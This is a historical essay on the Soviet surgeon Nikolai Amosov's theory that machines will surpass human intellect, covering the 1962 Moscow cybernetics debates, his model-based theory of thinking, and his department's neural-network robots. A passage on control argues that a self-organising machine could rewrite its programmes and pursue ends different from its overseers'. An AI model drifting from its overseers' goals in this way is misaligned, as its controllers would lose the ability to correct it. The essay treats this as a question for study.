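# Nikolai Amosov's view that artificial intelligence will exceed human intellect

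## Before 1965: a surgeon in Soviet cybernetics and the dispute over whether a machine can surpass man

Nikolai Mikhailovich Amosov (1913–2002) was a heart surgeon in Kiev who argued, from the 1960s into the last years of his life, that artificial intelligence will exceed human intellect. His reasoning, which he first set out in a monograph of 1965 and a booklet of 1968, was that thinking consists of building models, that a machine can build them too, and that a machine need not stop at the size of a brain. He had an unusual post from which to argue this. Alongside his clinic he headed the department of biological cybernetics at the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, by the usual dating from 1959 to 1990. (The centenary article *Академіку Миколі Михайловичу Амосову — 100 років* (2013) has him founding it in 1960, and the Ukrainian research register UkrINTEI has him as its head until 1988 and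 an adviser afterwards.)

Cybernetics is the study of control and information in machines, living things and societies. In *Cybernetics*, an entry for a Soviet encyclopedia of physics, Kitov (1962) defined it as the science of the general laws of control and communication in organised systems. Soviet research on artificial intelligence was also called cybernetics. Amosov used *model* to mean a system whose structure and function reflect, in simplified form, those of another system. A *heuristic model* is a working model of a hypothesis, in which an expert guesses the missing numbers and corrects them later. For instance, a doctor who knows that falling blood pressure speeds up the heart, but not by how much, can estimate the figure, run the model, and correct the estimate when measurements come in.

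### Why a surgeon wanted models

According to the dates in Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Amosov, Nikolai* (1984), Amosov finished a mechanical college in Cherepovets in 1932, the Arkhangelsk Medical Institute in 1939 and, by correspondence, the Soviet Industrial Institute in 1940. In between, he worked for three years as a shift mechanic at a power station, and for his engineering diploma he designed an aircraft with a steam-turbine engine. He was the leading surgeon of a mobile field hospital during the war, then became known for lung operations in Bryansk. He moved to Kiev in 1952 and began operating on hearts there in 1955. He and his colleagues built a heart-lung machine, which takes over the patient's circulation during an operation, and he was among the first in the country to use one.

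Amosov recalled that he had wanted to do physiology, but the only postgraduate place was in surgery. *Меморіальний кабінет-музей академіка М.М. Амосова* (2024), the guide to his memorial museum from the Національний інститут серцево-судинної хірургії імені М.М. Амосова, gives this account in his own words. He pursued his interest in notebooks, working on hypotheses about the mechanisms of thinking and about how the body's regulating systems act on one another. If his memory is right, he was working on both subjects of his later department, the body and the mind, before the war, and so before Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) gave the field its name.

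He also had a medical reason. According to *Академіку Миколі Михайловичу Амосову — 100 років*, he expected cybernetics to make medicine an exact science, and he thought the main task of future medicine was to regulate the body artificially to match a set programme. For that, a list of symptoms is less useful to a doctor than a model that predicts how one organ will respond when another changes, and roughly how much. The same article describes creating artificial reason (in Russian *iskusstvenny razum*) as his dream. The brain is also a regulating system, so the step from regulating the body to creating artificial reason was probably smaller for him than it looks.

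### From pseudoscience to state programme

A few years earlier, no Soviet doctor could have run such a department. In May 1950 the journalist Boris Agapov ridiculed American "thinking machines" in *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, other periodicals followed, and librarians took Wiener's book out of circulation. The 1954 *Short Philosophical Dictionary* defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" with which capitalists allegedly hoped to replace the living, thinking worker, who fights for his interests, with a machine. The campaign was small, about ten publications in all, and few of the critics had seen Wiener's text. Крушанов (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР*, goes further and argues for revising the accepted view that Soviet philosophers persecuted the field.

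The change came after Stalin's death. In 1955 the philosophy journal *Voprosy Filosofii* published an article by Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Aleksei Lyapunov, which Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, calls the first positive coverage of cybernetics in the Soviet scientific press. They deliberately avoided philosophy and presented the subject as information theory, the theory of computers and the theory of automatic control. Wiener's book came out in Russian in 1958. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences formed a Council on Cybernetics under the engineer Aksel Berg, which gave the field a national programme and funding. Shreyder's *Cybernetics* (1959) explained the subject to doctors in the *Great Medical Encyclopedia*.

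CIA analysts (1964) reviewed the open Soviet literature for a study titled *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*. They concluded that Soviet officials wanted decision-making machines to run an economy that was becoming too complicated for people, who had either too little data to decide on or far too much. They also reported that many Soviet researchers believed the human brain, after a long and slow evolution, had reached certain limits of memory and speed. A perfect copy would have the same limits, they reasoned, so tasks beyond those limits would require machine "brains" that surpass the human one. Amosov was therefore not alone in expecting machines to overtake the brain, and people close to the Soviet programme already saw building such machines as a practical need.

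### The Moscow conference of 1962

The liveliest subject at a conference on the philosophical problems of cybernetics, held in Moscow in June 1962, was whether such a machine was possible. (The CIA gives this date. *The Philosophical Questions of Cybernetics* (Semkov, 1962), a report for the Academy's journal, gives 1–2 July in its English translation.) About 1,000 specialists attended, including mathematicians, philosophers, engineers and physicians, and the Party Committee of the Academy's Presidium was one of the sponsors. Participants mainly discussed whether models can reproduce human thought, whether a machine can surpass man, particularly in creative work such as posing new problems, and whether a machine can be conscious.

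Hardly anyone disputed that models can reproduce thought, since machines had already copied some intellectual and sensory functions. Viktor Glushkov, the mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, where Amosov worked, made the fullest argument. He reasoned that everything a thinking system exchanges with the outside world can be written as words in some standard alphabet, so all of its activity amounts to turning some words into others according to rules. A few of these rules may involve chance, and a few may change the other rules over time in response to the surroundings. The brain's full set of rules could be infinite, but Glushkov thought a model with enough of the essential ones would come to process information as the brain does. A digital computer can carry out any transformation of words for which someone can write a program, so in theory it can model any thought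 process.

The conference divided over whether a machine can surpass man. Pyotr Anokhin, a leading neurophysiologist, argued that a machine can only solve problems that people assign to it, using algorithms (step-by-step procedures) that people supply. Glushkov and the automation specialist A. A. Feldbaum answered that some existing machines, while working on a complicated problem, already posed and solved a series of smaller problems on their own. According to Semkov, Glushkov also argued more generally that a man who can teach a machine a program can't necessarily carry it out himself, and that even a simple program that chooses each step by the result of the last can arrive at facts its author did not know.

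An experiment from those years partly supports both sides. Mark Ayzerman, at the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow, taught a machine to tell handwritten digits apart without specifying which features to look for. His method treats each written digit as a point in a space of many dimensions and assumes that all versions of the same digit lie close together. In training, the machine learned which points stood for different digits, laid planes at random between them, and then erased the pieces of plane that separated nothing. Trained on 40 samples of each of five digits and tested on 120 of each, it recognised 83 to 89 percent correctly. A second method gave every training point an influence that weakens with distance, and assigned a new sample to whichever digit had the strongest influence at that spot. It made no errors on the five digits after ten training samples of each,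 and scored 85 percent on all ten digits. Anokhin could fairly have said that Ayzerman set the problem and wrote both algorithms. But nobody had told the machine what a 5 looks like, and Anokhin's argument depends on whether what a machine learns this way still counts as put there by man.

According to the CIA's account, Glushkov allowed that a machine can be "smarter" than one person, or even a group, but not than human society as a whole. He reasoned that because people made machines for their own use, and not the other way round, man's part in thought and cognition will always be the more important. This argument is weaker than the rest of his case. The fact that people made machines for their own use may settle whose purposes a machine serves, but it doesn't limit what the machine can work out. Glushkov's own examples suggest that machines could exceed the limit he set. He said that a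 machine smarter than its creator had become a practical matter in planning the national economy. He also suggested that a machine given the rules of heredity, mutation and natural selection could calculate the whole course of evolution, up to any level of consciousness. His colleagues in Kiev had tried this on a small scale, with what Semkov calls "very interesting results", though Semkov does not describe them.

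### Could the machine be conscious?

The sharpest exchanges were about consciousness. One group treated the mind as a "black box", known only by its inputs and outputs. They argued that we consider other people conscious because they respond to things much as we do, so we should also consider a machine conscious if it responds the same way. Their opponents held that consciousness has a subjective side, which grew out of labour and social relations over human history, and that a machine has no such history.

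The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov said that life and thought should be defined by what a system does and how it is organised, regardless of its material. For him, to model a system is to build a new one from different elements, with the same organisation in its essential features. A sufficiently complete model of a living or thinking being is therefore itself a living or thinking being. This definition of "model" is stricter than that of the CIA's analysts, who required only that a model give the same output as the original for the same input. Amosov's definition, which requires similar structure as well as function, is closer to Kolmogorov's.

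Kolmogorov had already defended the position in an April 1961 lecture, "Automatons and Life", later printed in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis, 1968). Friedrich Engels had defined life as the form of existence of protein bodies. Kolmogorov said this was a good definition as long as people knew only life on Earth, but space travellers might meet beings of another structure, perhaps something like a mould spread over rocks. He also addressed a mathematical objection. Any sufficiently rich formal system contains meaningful questions that cannot be answered within it, and some people concluded that machines can handle the formal work but only humans can find the right answer. Kolmogorov replied that this sets the standard for "thought" so high that humans fail it too, since no person can answer every question.

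Kolmogorov was just as hard on enthusiasts. Some engineers had announced machines that composed music. Such a machine might store about seventy melodies, take four notes from one, find the same four in another, and copy the note that came next. Kolmogorov thought this imitated only the outward side of composing, because nobody could yet say how a being that wants music differs from one that doesn't. He also made fun of a speaker who wanted to hand medicine over to specialists in automatic control, and said that anyone who hoped to contribute to medicine had to master it first. Amosov, who held both diplomas and had a clinic, met that condition better than most people in the field.

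The weak point in Kolmogorov's conclusion is the phrase "sufficiently complete". Two years before the conference, others had already argued over what a machine would lack. M. N. Andryushchenko wrote in a philosophy journal that a machine has no aims, needs or criteria of its own. On this argument, an organism must exchange matter with its surroundings or die, and its needs, and eventually its thinking, grow out of that, whereas a computer can be switched off without harm. Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in (1960), in *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, replied that a machine could draw up several possible programs for itself and pick the best by a general criterion, for example the preservation of its own structure, and that this would amount to setting itself a goal. Both sides claimed dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy, so it did not settle the matter. In the reply's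 own example a person still supplies the criterion, while the critics wanted a machine with needs of its own.

The two accounts of the conference differ on which side was winning. The CIA's analysts thought Kolmogorov's school was, mainly because Glushkov and the Borshchev group agreed with it. Semkov wrote that there was not yet enough basis for a clear solution to the problem of brain and machine. His verdict seems safer, because even in 1968 Berg and colleagues maintained in their foreword that machines, including those that write their own programs, do intellectual work only because man has built them for a purpose. Anokhin had said very nearly the same thing.

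Semkov does not list Amosov among the speakers, but Amosov was already working on the subject. In 1962 the Ukrainian Academy's Cybernetics Council sponsored two seminars in Kiev. Glushkov led the one on the automation of thinking, and Amosov led the one on biocybernetics, which covered topics from the coding of information in nerves to self-organising networks of neurons and the "psychic activity" of man. According to the department's own history, *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, by 1964 he had a hypothesis of how the brain processes information and meant it to cover the whole brain of a person living in society, whereas others modelled memory or perception separately. His director had already granted that a machine could think, and even outthink its maker, but not that it could outthink society, for a reason that had little to do with how brains or machines are built. Amosov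 focused on how they are built, asking what in a brain sets the level of its intelligence and whether a machine that works on the same principles would run into the same limit.

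## 1965 to 1969: why a machine could outgrow the brain

Amosov argued that intelligence depends on how many models a system can hold and how general the highest of them are, and that a machine has room for far more models, and far more general ones, than a brain. His 1965 monograph was called *Modeling of Thinking and of the Mind*. His 1968 booklet, *Modelling of Complex Systems*, explained the theory to general readers and had a print run of 20,000 copies, priced at 15 kopecks each.

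The monograph could have got him into trouble. According to *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, Soviet scientists gave it a "weakly aggressive" reception, but it was not officially rejected, as it would have been five or ten years earlier. Traditional physiologists had just lost much of a long public dispute over Pavlov's theories, and some psychologists had begun to treat mental processes as information processing. Amosov's position as a deputy of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, apparently also helped by making his theories look ideologically acceptable. His department says it used the book as its "bible" for a couple of decades. A New York publisher brought out an English translation, Amosov's *Modeling of thinking and the mind* (1967). *Artificial Reason* followed in 1969; its title appears as "Artificial Mind" in the English version of Amosov's *Algorithm of intellect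 and its evolution* (1979).

### Knowing is modelling

Amosov began the booklet with illness, the difficulty of bringing up children, and social relations, which he thought keep people from being happy. He blamed all three on people's inability to control complex systems such as the body and the mind, which he thought were too complicated for a human brain to know exactly. He hoped that machines could know them better, so from the outset he wanted machines to exceed the brain in at least this ability.

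Amosov held that to know something is to have a model of it in the cortex, made of nerve cells and their connections. The model simplifies the thing and usually distorts it too. In an essay of the same year for Berg and colleagues, "Modeling: A Tool for Prediction and Control", he wrote that a computer works in roughly the same way. It holds some information and a program, takes in new information about an object, and produces a new model, which is the solution to the problem. He used the term *modelling installation* for anything that builds and runs models, including brains and computers.

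Amosov next separated what a system does from what it consists of. He used *programme* to mean the sequence of changes that a system's structure contains and outside influences set off. He noted that when a man obeys a spoken command, the sequence of vibrations in the air sets off his movements, rather than the vibrations themselves. He argued that such information determines what a complex system does more than matter and energy do, and concluded that one could in principle replace the physical processes and keep the programme. He saw life as a set of programmes that run mainly in proteins, and thought an artificial system could also move, grow, adapt and respond to stimuli.

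This is close to what Kolmogorov had said in Moscow, but Amosov argued for it less fully. His example shows that a message does not depend on its carrier, since the same order would work in writing, but not that the man who obeys could be rebuilt from other materials. The theory depends on this second claim, which is harder to establish.

Amosov also called consciousness a programme, a word he said he chose deliberately. Its first stage is attention, in which the brain strengthens the most important model of the moment and holds back the rest. In people, consciousness also separates the real from the imagined and the present from the remembered, and it includes models of other people. Faced with a choice, a person imagines several actions, notes how pleasant or unpleasant each would be for himself and those close to him, and carries out the one with the best balance.

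If consciousness is a programme that can survive a change of material, then a machine could be conscious. Amosov did not draw this conclusion in the booklet, but he came close to it in the essay for Berg and colleagues. There he sketched the brain as a set of connected blocks, one labelled "consciousness-attention". He wrote that an artificial device could reproduce the whole scheme, and that the difficulties were "more of a technical than of a fundamental nature".

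### Storeys of models

Amosov compares modelling installations by their *storeys*, layers of models in which each layer recognises patterns in the layer below. His example in the booklet has receptors *a* to *h* on the first storey, each either active or at rest. The second storey has models *A* to *H*, each connected to particular receptors, and the third has models labelled with Greek letters. If something outside activates receptors *a*, *b*, *d* and *f*, they excite *A* and *B* on the second storey, which together excite the single model α on the third. *A* stands for only *a* and *b*, while α stands for the whole picture.

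The same scheme works for sequences. For example, a receptor switching on and off over six ticks of a clock might produce 101 110. Models on the second storey each recognise a group of three ticks, and a model on the third storey recognises one group followed by another. Amosov used this to explain foresight. When a sequence has occurred often enough, its beginning alone can excite the model of the whole, so an animal can act before the rest has happened. Higher storeys hold longer sequences, so they let the animal look further ahead. This is probably the best reason he gave for treating the number of storeys as a measure of intelligence.

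In the simple example, information loss can be avoided because the connections are fixed and α always means the same four receptors. A brain matches patterns only approximately. If five similar combinations on the second storey all excite the same model on the third, that model doesn't show which of the five occurred. The losses grow with every storey. Separate models of "qualities", such as the strength and speed of a stimulus, recover part of the lost information, much as tone of voice can change the meaning of a sentence. The stored patterns also change with time and with the state of the system, which makes the system's knowledge subjective.

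Amosov accepted these losses as unavoidable in knowing anything complicated, since a memory that kept every detail would have to be unimaginably large. The fullest knowledge includes both the original picture and the meanings drawn from it. It seems to follow, though he did not say so, that a larger memory helps both by making room for more storeys and by keeping more of the detail lost in the higher ones.

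### What "smarter" means

Amosov defined one system as "smarter" than another if it contains more models and more high storeys of meaning. This definition doesn't consider how accurate the models are. Elsewhere in the booklet, he wrote that a model's accuracy depends on the kind of model and on how the modeller's capacity compares with the complexity of the object.

He also thought that a model could be smarter than all its makers together. Before computers, each scientist described his own part of a subject, and only a genius could combine the parts into one working model, in his head. With computers, each scientist can write his part as a program. Joining the programs is hard, but the combined model may show effects that every contributor missed, because none of them could run anything so complicated in his head.

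People have long written things down to get round the limits of a single brain, but Amosov regarded a book as a static model. It "comes alive" only when somebody reads it, and each reader then builds his own version. Drawings and formulas have the same defect. So however large the library is, the working model still has to fit inside a head. Computers had produced the first complex models that could run without passing through a brain, and he considered this a very important step.

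Amosov wrote that the "power" of the human brain had, until recently, limited what mankind could model. He thought that computers, if they went on improving, could become modelling installations with almost unlimited possibilities, able to learn, to improve and even to organise themselves. He did not expect human biology to change quickly. In the essay for Berg and colleagues, he compared the number of cells in the brain with the far greater number of atoms in the body, and concluded that a brain cannot fully reflect even the organism it belongs to.

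This is a fairly good argument for why a machine's limit might be higher than a brain's, and why collecting more books or more experts would not remove the difference. It does not show that any machine will reach that higher limit, because a machine with room for more models would still need a way to form the right ones.

### Four classes of system

Amosov ended his survey of complex systems with a classification, in which each class processes information more freely than the one before:

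| Class | Structure | Code | New quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Cell | Rigid, made of proteins and other complex molecules | Chemical | Variability through mutation |
| II. Complex organism with a cortex | Rigid, made of cells | Chemical code and nerve impulses; movements as the outward code | Limited self-organisation, through learned connections in the cortex |
| III. Human society | Very variable and flexible, made of people, models and things | Models and things | Great self-organisation, through creativity and the making of things |
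| IV. Hypothetical system of "machines" (artificial modelling installations) | Flexible and unrestricted, made of artificial elements | Various | Unlimited self-organisation and spread |

He added that the change from one class to the next had been gradual, and that the last class might never appear.

Amosov placed the machines after society, whereas Glushkov had said that no machine could be smarter than society as a whole. Amosov did not present this as a disagreement, and in the booklet he mentioned Glushkov only for his plan to manage the economy by computer. But his reasons for the fourth class are hard to reconcile with Glushkov's limit.

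Amosov used "self-organisation" to mean a system's ability to form new elements and connections, and in people he equated it with creativity. He described creative thought as combining existing models in new ways, through a programme of search or by chance, and then fixing the combination in memory. This process does not require a human being. If self-organisation also amounts to creativity in machines, unlimited self-organisation would mean unlimited creativity, although he did not put it that way. He also drew a diagram of society with broken lines from the computers to nature, technology, people and books. In the caption, he explained that computers carried out people's will at the time but would have connections of their own in future.

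### Artificial intellect, and how soon

Amosov's *artificial intellect* (in Russian *iskusstvenny intellekt*) was far more modest than the fourth class. He meant a heuristic model of how the brain processes meaning, leaving out its emotional side. It would learn to deal with verbal information and take over much of the work of processing the rapidly growing scientific literature. It would not yet be a "model of a personality", which would also need programmes of creativity and will.

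The missing emotional side is a large omission on his own theory. Feelings supply the brain with drive, direct its attention and decide between possible actions. A machine without them could sort and connect meanings, but it would need somebody else to tell it what to do. (This is an inference, but it fits his remark that a controlling system either receives its goal from outside or creates one for itself.)

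He listed five obstacles to good working models of complex systems:

1. Science does not know the fine molecular structure of living things. Modellers have to start at a higher level and may lose the most valuable information.
2. Nobody has figures for how cells, organs and people respond to what acts on them. Physiology and psychology have plenty of facts and theories, but these are qualitative and often contradictory, so the experiments have to start again.
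3. The calculations take too long. The machine must recompute every element at short intervals, and with several thousand elements the results would come too late to be useful.
4. Nobody has solved the problem of turning words into images or working structures, as the cortex does with a description.
5. The specialists who study complex systems do not know enough mathematics or cybernetics.

Because of these obstacles, he wrote, nobody could count on having satisfactory models soon. The measurements alone would take decades. Rather than wait for them, he proposed that specialists start on heuristic models at once. He also hoped for better machines, including ones that calculate along several parallel channels and groups of machines joined into one.

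The forecast of decades is about measuring organisms and people. Amosov gave no date in the booklet for a machine that surpasses human intellect. By his own principles, some of the obstacles may not apply to such a machine. If a programme does not depend on its material, a machine can think without anyone knowing the molecular structure of a nerve cell. Slow calculation and the problem of words would still be obstacles.

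Amosov expected most from networks of simple elements, connected somewhat like neurons. He thought step-by-step algorithms were suitable only for narrower tasks, such as diagnosis, translation and even "machine conversation". But learning through use was already hard to reproduce in electronic networks, and self-organisation, in which a network forms new connections and takes in new elements, was "extremely difficult" to achieve. His fourth class depends on self-organisation. He counted an artificial intellect with people's creative energy among the fundamentally new discoveries that no model of society could foresee.

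He did use a definite date in fiction. SF Encyclopedia's *Amosov, N* describes his novel *Notes from the Future*, first published in the magazine *Nauka i Zhizn* in 1965, in which a frozen man wakes in 1991. Doctors cure his leukaemia, and immortality has become possible. A date in a novel is weak evidence of what its author expected, and the advances described here are medical.

### Who can control what

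As a surgeon, Amosov had a practical reason to think about control, because he had to manage bodies he only partly understood. According to the booklet, a controller needs a model of the object as it is, a model of the state the object should reach, and some idea of how the controller's own actions will change the object. The controller does not have to be smarter than the object, but if it is simpler, it cannot in principle model the object very accurately.

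Doctors and teachers still manage because living systems correct small errors themselves and feedback shows the controller when to change course. This stops working when the system's own regulation is failing. Medicine proves powerless with gravely ill patients, who need exact treatment. Control also becomes less certain as systems become more creative, because their programmes are harder to predict. The controller must then avoid both ignoring feedback and overreacting to it, and should keep alternatives in reserve.

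Amosov wanted machines to help with this partly because people get carried away. A model in the brain grows stronger with use, and if feedback is weak, it can distort a person's whole picture of the present and future. He thought societies inherit this weakness. Machines' knowledge would still be limited and subjective, like that of anything that makes models, but they could at least avoid infatuations. He acknowledged, however, that a complex model has to teach itself and in doing so changes the programmes it started with. His only reply to this concern was, "However, it can be regulated."

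His account of the brain is a reason to doubt this. In animals, the cortex mostly serves the instincts. In people, long training allows it to suppress the instincts and follow programmes that society has put there, even against the body's needs. So learning had overridden the original programmes in the most powerful self-learning installation that Amosov knew. He did not make the comparison himself. He might have answered that society directs this learning through upbringing, and that engineers could direct a machine's learning in the same way. But on the first page of the booklet he had complained that upbringing was not efficient enough.

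His rules for control raise another difficulty that he did not discuss. The people in charge of a fourth-class system would be simpler than the system and would have an inaccurate model of it, while its capacity to reorganise itself would have no limit. They also could not rely on it to correct itself as a doctor relies on a patient's body, which normally works towards the same end as the doctor, because a machine that had changed its programmes might correct itself towards a different end. In the essay for Berg and colleagues, Amosov wrote that a model of society made of robots with a creative programme would begin to develop by itself, along different paths from the real society. The claim that a machine "can be regulated" is reasonable for the machines of 1968, which were much simpler than the people who programmed them, but he gave no grounds for extending it to machines as complex as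 their programmers or more so.

### Choosing a society by model

The machines he actually proposed to use were advisers. The simplest would test each step on a model before anyone applied it to the real system, then correct the model from the result. He suggested this for the heart-lung machine when surgeons cool a patient for a difficult operation. Flow, temperature, gas mixture and drugs all have to change together, and nobody can fully predict how the body will react.

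He thought much the same method could work for a country. Researchers would agree on criteria, build heuristic models of different social systems, calculate how each behaves under various conditions, and recommend the best. The country would then model the transition, rebuild itself to match the recommended system, and keep correcting the model along the way. His criteria were the greatest happiness of the citizens, stability (meaning lasting well-being), and a capacity for progress.

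The basic element of such a model would be a generalised person, with figures for how outside influences affect work, rest, laziness and, in the end, happiness. Amosov believed happiness could be measured by adding up the excitation of the brain's pleasant centres over time and subtracting that of the unpleasant ones. He knew this was not straightforward, because people get used to a constant pleasure and stop feeling it.

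The criteria also conflict. In the essay for Berg and colleagues, he explained that restrictions can make a state more stable but reduce happiness and progress, while too much freedom can endanger both progress and stability, since people are easily carried away. He wanted the laws to have a conservative element but also to change sensibly as society develops. But he gave no rule for deciding how much happiness a given amount of stability is worth. A model can calculate the consequences of each choice, but it cannot supply that rule, so the people who set the weights would largely decide which society ranks highest.

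Amosov was politically careful, though not entirely orthodox. In the essay he based the model of ideology on Marxism-Leninism and the Party's programme. In the booklet he remarked that some governments seek pleasure only for the rulers, and that one should never declare a chosen path the only possible one. He applied the second remark to complex systems in general, but a Soviet reader could easily have taken it to include the state. He also wrote that the models' results called for caution as long as the figures for people remained rough and the structure of the model reflected its author's views.

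## 1970 to 1989: the prediction stated outright, and what his department built

In the early 1970s Amosov went from treating machines that outgrow the brain as a possibility to predicting them. In *Modeling of intelligence*, Amosov (1974) wrote that models "isomorphic to the algorithmic structure of human intelligence" would become possible in the "nondistant future", and that "ultimately these models will surpass human intelligence". He added that an artificial intelligence based on such models and on physiologists' findings about the brain could greatly speed up science.

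He probably wrote this in 1972, only four years after the booklet. Library records date the English translation to 1974, but it is in volume 8 of the journal *Cybernetics*. Volume 15 contains a translation from the 1979 issues of the Russian original, *Kibernetika*, so at one volume a year, volume 8 corresponds to 1972.

His wording had become firmer in those four years. In the 1968 booklet he had called it "quite conceivable" that people would create artificial systems with programmes of movement, growth and adaptation, and had warned that his fourth class, machines with unlimited self-organisation, might never appear. Now he wrote "will", though he still wrote "we believe". He introduced the prediction by remarking that every hypothesis excites interest and stimulates research, so he apparently regarded it as a hypothesis worth working on, not something he had shown.

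No obvious change had removed the obstacles he had listed in 1968, and his department had not yet finished a robot. His new confidence probably came partly from the different target. In the booklet he discussed models of bodies and societies as well as minds, and he expected the measurements for these to take decades. A model of the algorithm of intelligence needs far fewer measurements of cells and organs. He may also have felt freer to speculate in a specialist journal than in a booklet for general readers.

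### What it means to copy an algorithm

Two systems are isomorphic if every part of one corresponds to exactly one part of the other and the relations between the parts are the same in both. A chess game played by post is isomorphic to the same game on a board because each written move corresponds to a movement of the pieces, although the materials are different. Amosov wanted the machine to match the *algorithmic* structure of intelligence, meaning the operations that a mind carries out and how they depend on one another, so it would not need anything resembling a nerve cell.

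Amosov had given a small example in the booklet of how a computer can do the work of his network of receptors and storeys. The computer searches a table that lists which combinations go with which models. Both systems compare an input with a standard, stored in the network's wiring or the computer's table, and pass on a more general result.

How much Amosov was predicting depends on how finely one describes the algorithm. If the description is only "perceive, evaluate, plan, act", a fairly simple program could match it without being intelligent in any interesting sense. If it includes what every neuron does, the modeller needs the measurements that Amosov thought would take decades. In the booklet he held that a modeller can treat the elements of a complex system as black boxes, which puts him somewhere between the two. But he also admitted there that a modeller who starts at too high a level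 may lose the most valuable information.

An "isomorphic" copy of the algorithm would not by itself "surpass" human intellect, so Amosov also needed his 1960s argument that a machine could run the same algorithm with more models and more storeys than a skull has room for. This assumes that the algorithm keeps working well as it grows, and his own theory gives some reason for doubt. He thought that information is lost at every storey, so a taller system loses more of it unless it also keeps more of the detail from below. A system with more models also has more of them active at once, which makes it harder to choose which to act on. Neither problem looks fatal, but both are reasons why a bigger machine might not be smarter.

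Amosov expected the isomorphic models, from which machines that surpass people could eventually come, in the "nondistant future". For the machines themselves he wrote only "ultimately", which could mean ten years after the first such model or two hundred.

He was most cautious about the benefit to science, where he wrote "it appears to us" and "can". In 1968 he had already wanted an artificial intellect to take over much of the work of processing scientific literature. It seems odd that he was surer machines would surpass human intelligence than that they would help scientists. Possibly he was thinking of machines of the near future, which would be no more intelligent than the scientists using them.

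### The algorithm of intellect

Amosov's prediction was about copying the mind's algorithm, which he described in several works. In *Intelligent Behaviour Systems Based on Semantic Networks*, Amosov, Kasatkin and colleagues (1973) described the main "psychological programs" as semantic networks, in which nodes stand for concepts and links stand for the relations between them. They proposed models of planning, decision making, forming complex concepts and evaluating situations, and reported some experiments. Amosov then covered the whole sequence, from perception through evaluation by feelings and planning to action, in an eight-page article, *Algorithm of intellect and its evolution* (1979), and in the book *Algorithms of the Mind*. Many of the components date from the 1960s.

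He had explained the perception step in the most detail. A receptor gathers energy from outside, holds it briefly, compares it with a permanently stored pattern, and sends out a signal if the two match. In the booklet's example, a nerve ending at the back of the eye sends one impulse for every ten quanta of light. Higher levels then do the same with the signals they receive from below. This requires two kinds of memory. Short-term memory is the activity of some elements, which fades when the stimulus stops, while long-term memory lies in the structure of the elements or the connections between them.

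The next step is evaluation by feelings. A man who steps into a road and recognises a car moves because he is afraid; recognition alone would give him no reason to. For Amosov, feelings mark situations and possible actions as pleasant or unpleasant, which lets the brain compare things that otherwise have nothing in common, such as a dry coat and a missed train. The artificial intellect he had proposed in 1968 left out emotions. An algorithm that includes them describes a machine closer to the "model of a personality" he had put off then, because it would have its own grounds for preferring one action to another.

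The man plans by weighing imagined actions, as Amosov had described in the booklet. He might step back, run across or wave at the driver. He then acts on the best plan and perceives what happens, which gives him new information for the next round. If the car turns off before it reaches him, he can drop the plan halfway through.

A brain has many models active at once, and they can conflict. Amosov had raised this problem in the booklet with his scheme of receptors and storeys. If receptors *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *f* are all active, they may excite several models on the storeys above, and these models may call for different actions. He thought sensible behaviour required "a special system", separate from the models, to strengthen one set of them and inhibit the rest. In people, he identified this system with attention, the first stage of consciousness.

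He wanted a separate system because he did not believe that complex systems are harmonious inside. In his view they came about gradually, through chance encounters between simpler systems that already had their own programmes, so their parts often work against one another. For example, a hungry animal that smells both food and a predator has one programme for approaching and another for running away, and doing half of each would be worse than doing either.

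The strengthening system must favour the most important model, but the brain uses feelings to evaluate importance, and it can't evaluate everything fully before it attends to anything. Presumably it must first make a rough evaluation, and attention then allows a fuller one. If the rough evaluation is wrong, the system may suppress the model the brain needed.

Strengthening also creates a problem for Amosov's 1968 hope that machines could avoid the infatuations that people are prone to. A machine isomorphic to the human mind would strengthen its favourite models and hold back their rivals, so it could presumably develop infatuations too, unless its designers departed from the human algorithm there. They might well do so, but then the machine would be better than people partly because it was not a faithful copy.

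### A cart in the park

E. M. Kussul, who co-wrote the 1973 paper, wanted to build robots. *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department* records that Amosov at first strongly objected to this "digression to hardware". He wanted to model the whole mind of a person living in society, and building a cart that avoids trees must have seemed an indirect way to do that. His colleagues reassured him, and Kussul, who later succeeded him as head of the department, started and supervised the work.

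The department built the cart, called TAIR, between 1972 and 1975. According to the department, it was the first autonomous transport robot in the USSR. It had three wheels, a rangefinder and touch sensors, and was controlled by a neural network. The network was built from physical circuits rather than programmed on a computer, with a transistor circuit for each node and a resistor for each link.

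The department was then at Amosov's heart clinic, so the researchers tested TAIR in the park nearby. They gave it the coordinates of a point, and it had to find its way there around people, trees and benches. In 1975 they showed a short film of it at the Fourth International Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Tbilisi.

They drew two lessons from the tests. A network built in hardware could, in principle, run an entirely autonomous robot. But dealing with a natural environment was so complicated that the network would have to be trainable. The second lesson is the more interesting one. If the builders fix every connection in advance, they have to foresee what the robot will meet, and even a park contains too much to foresee. Amosov had written in 1968 that learning through use was hard to reproduce in electronic networks, and the robot now showed how badly his department needed it. (The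 idea of a machine that learns was not new. Ayzerman's had learned to recognise handwritten digits more than ten years earlier, but it did not have to steer around anybody.)

In 1979 the department built a prototype called MALYSH to find out what trainable robots with neural networks could do. In 1980 and 1981 it built STAR to test the control algorithms for a larger transport robot based on a commercial truck loader. By then robotics had become popular in the USSR, and the Party and the government had issued direct instructions on its importance. This gave many artificial intelligence researchers a place to work.

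The department developed MAVR, the last of the family, between 1984 and 1986 for the Ministry of Defence, which wanted a robot that could cross rough ground by itself. Its barrel-shaped wheels housed and protected the control circuits. Rangefinders and optical and touch sensors fed a neural network on an onboard computer, a decision-making block chose a direction or other action, and the robot's mechanisms carried it out. The boom in robotics faded when it became clear that Soviet industry could not make effective use of such sophisticated robots.

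The department also applied neural networks to work closer to Amosov's medical interests. Its VESTA system helped experts turn their knowledge, including vague judgements that are hard to write down as rules, into a network that could then support decisions. The system resembles the heuristic models he had proposed in the 1960s.

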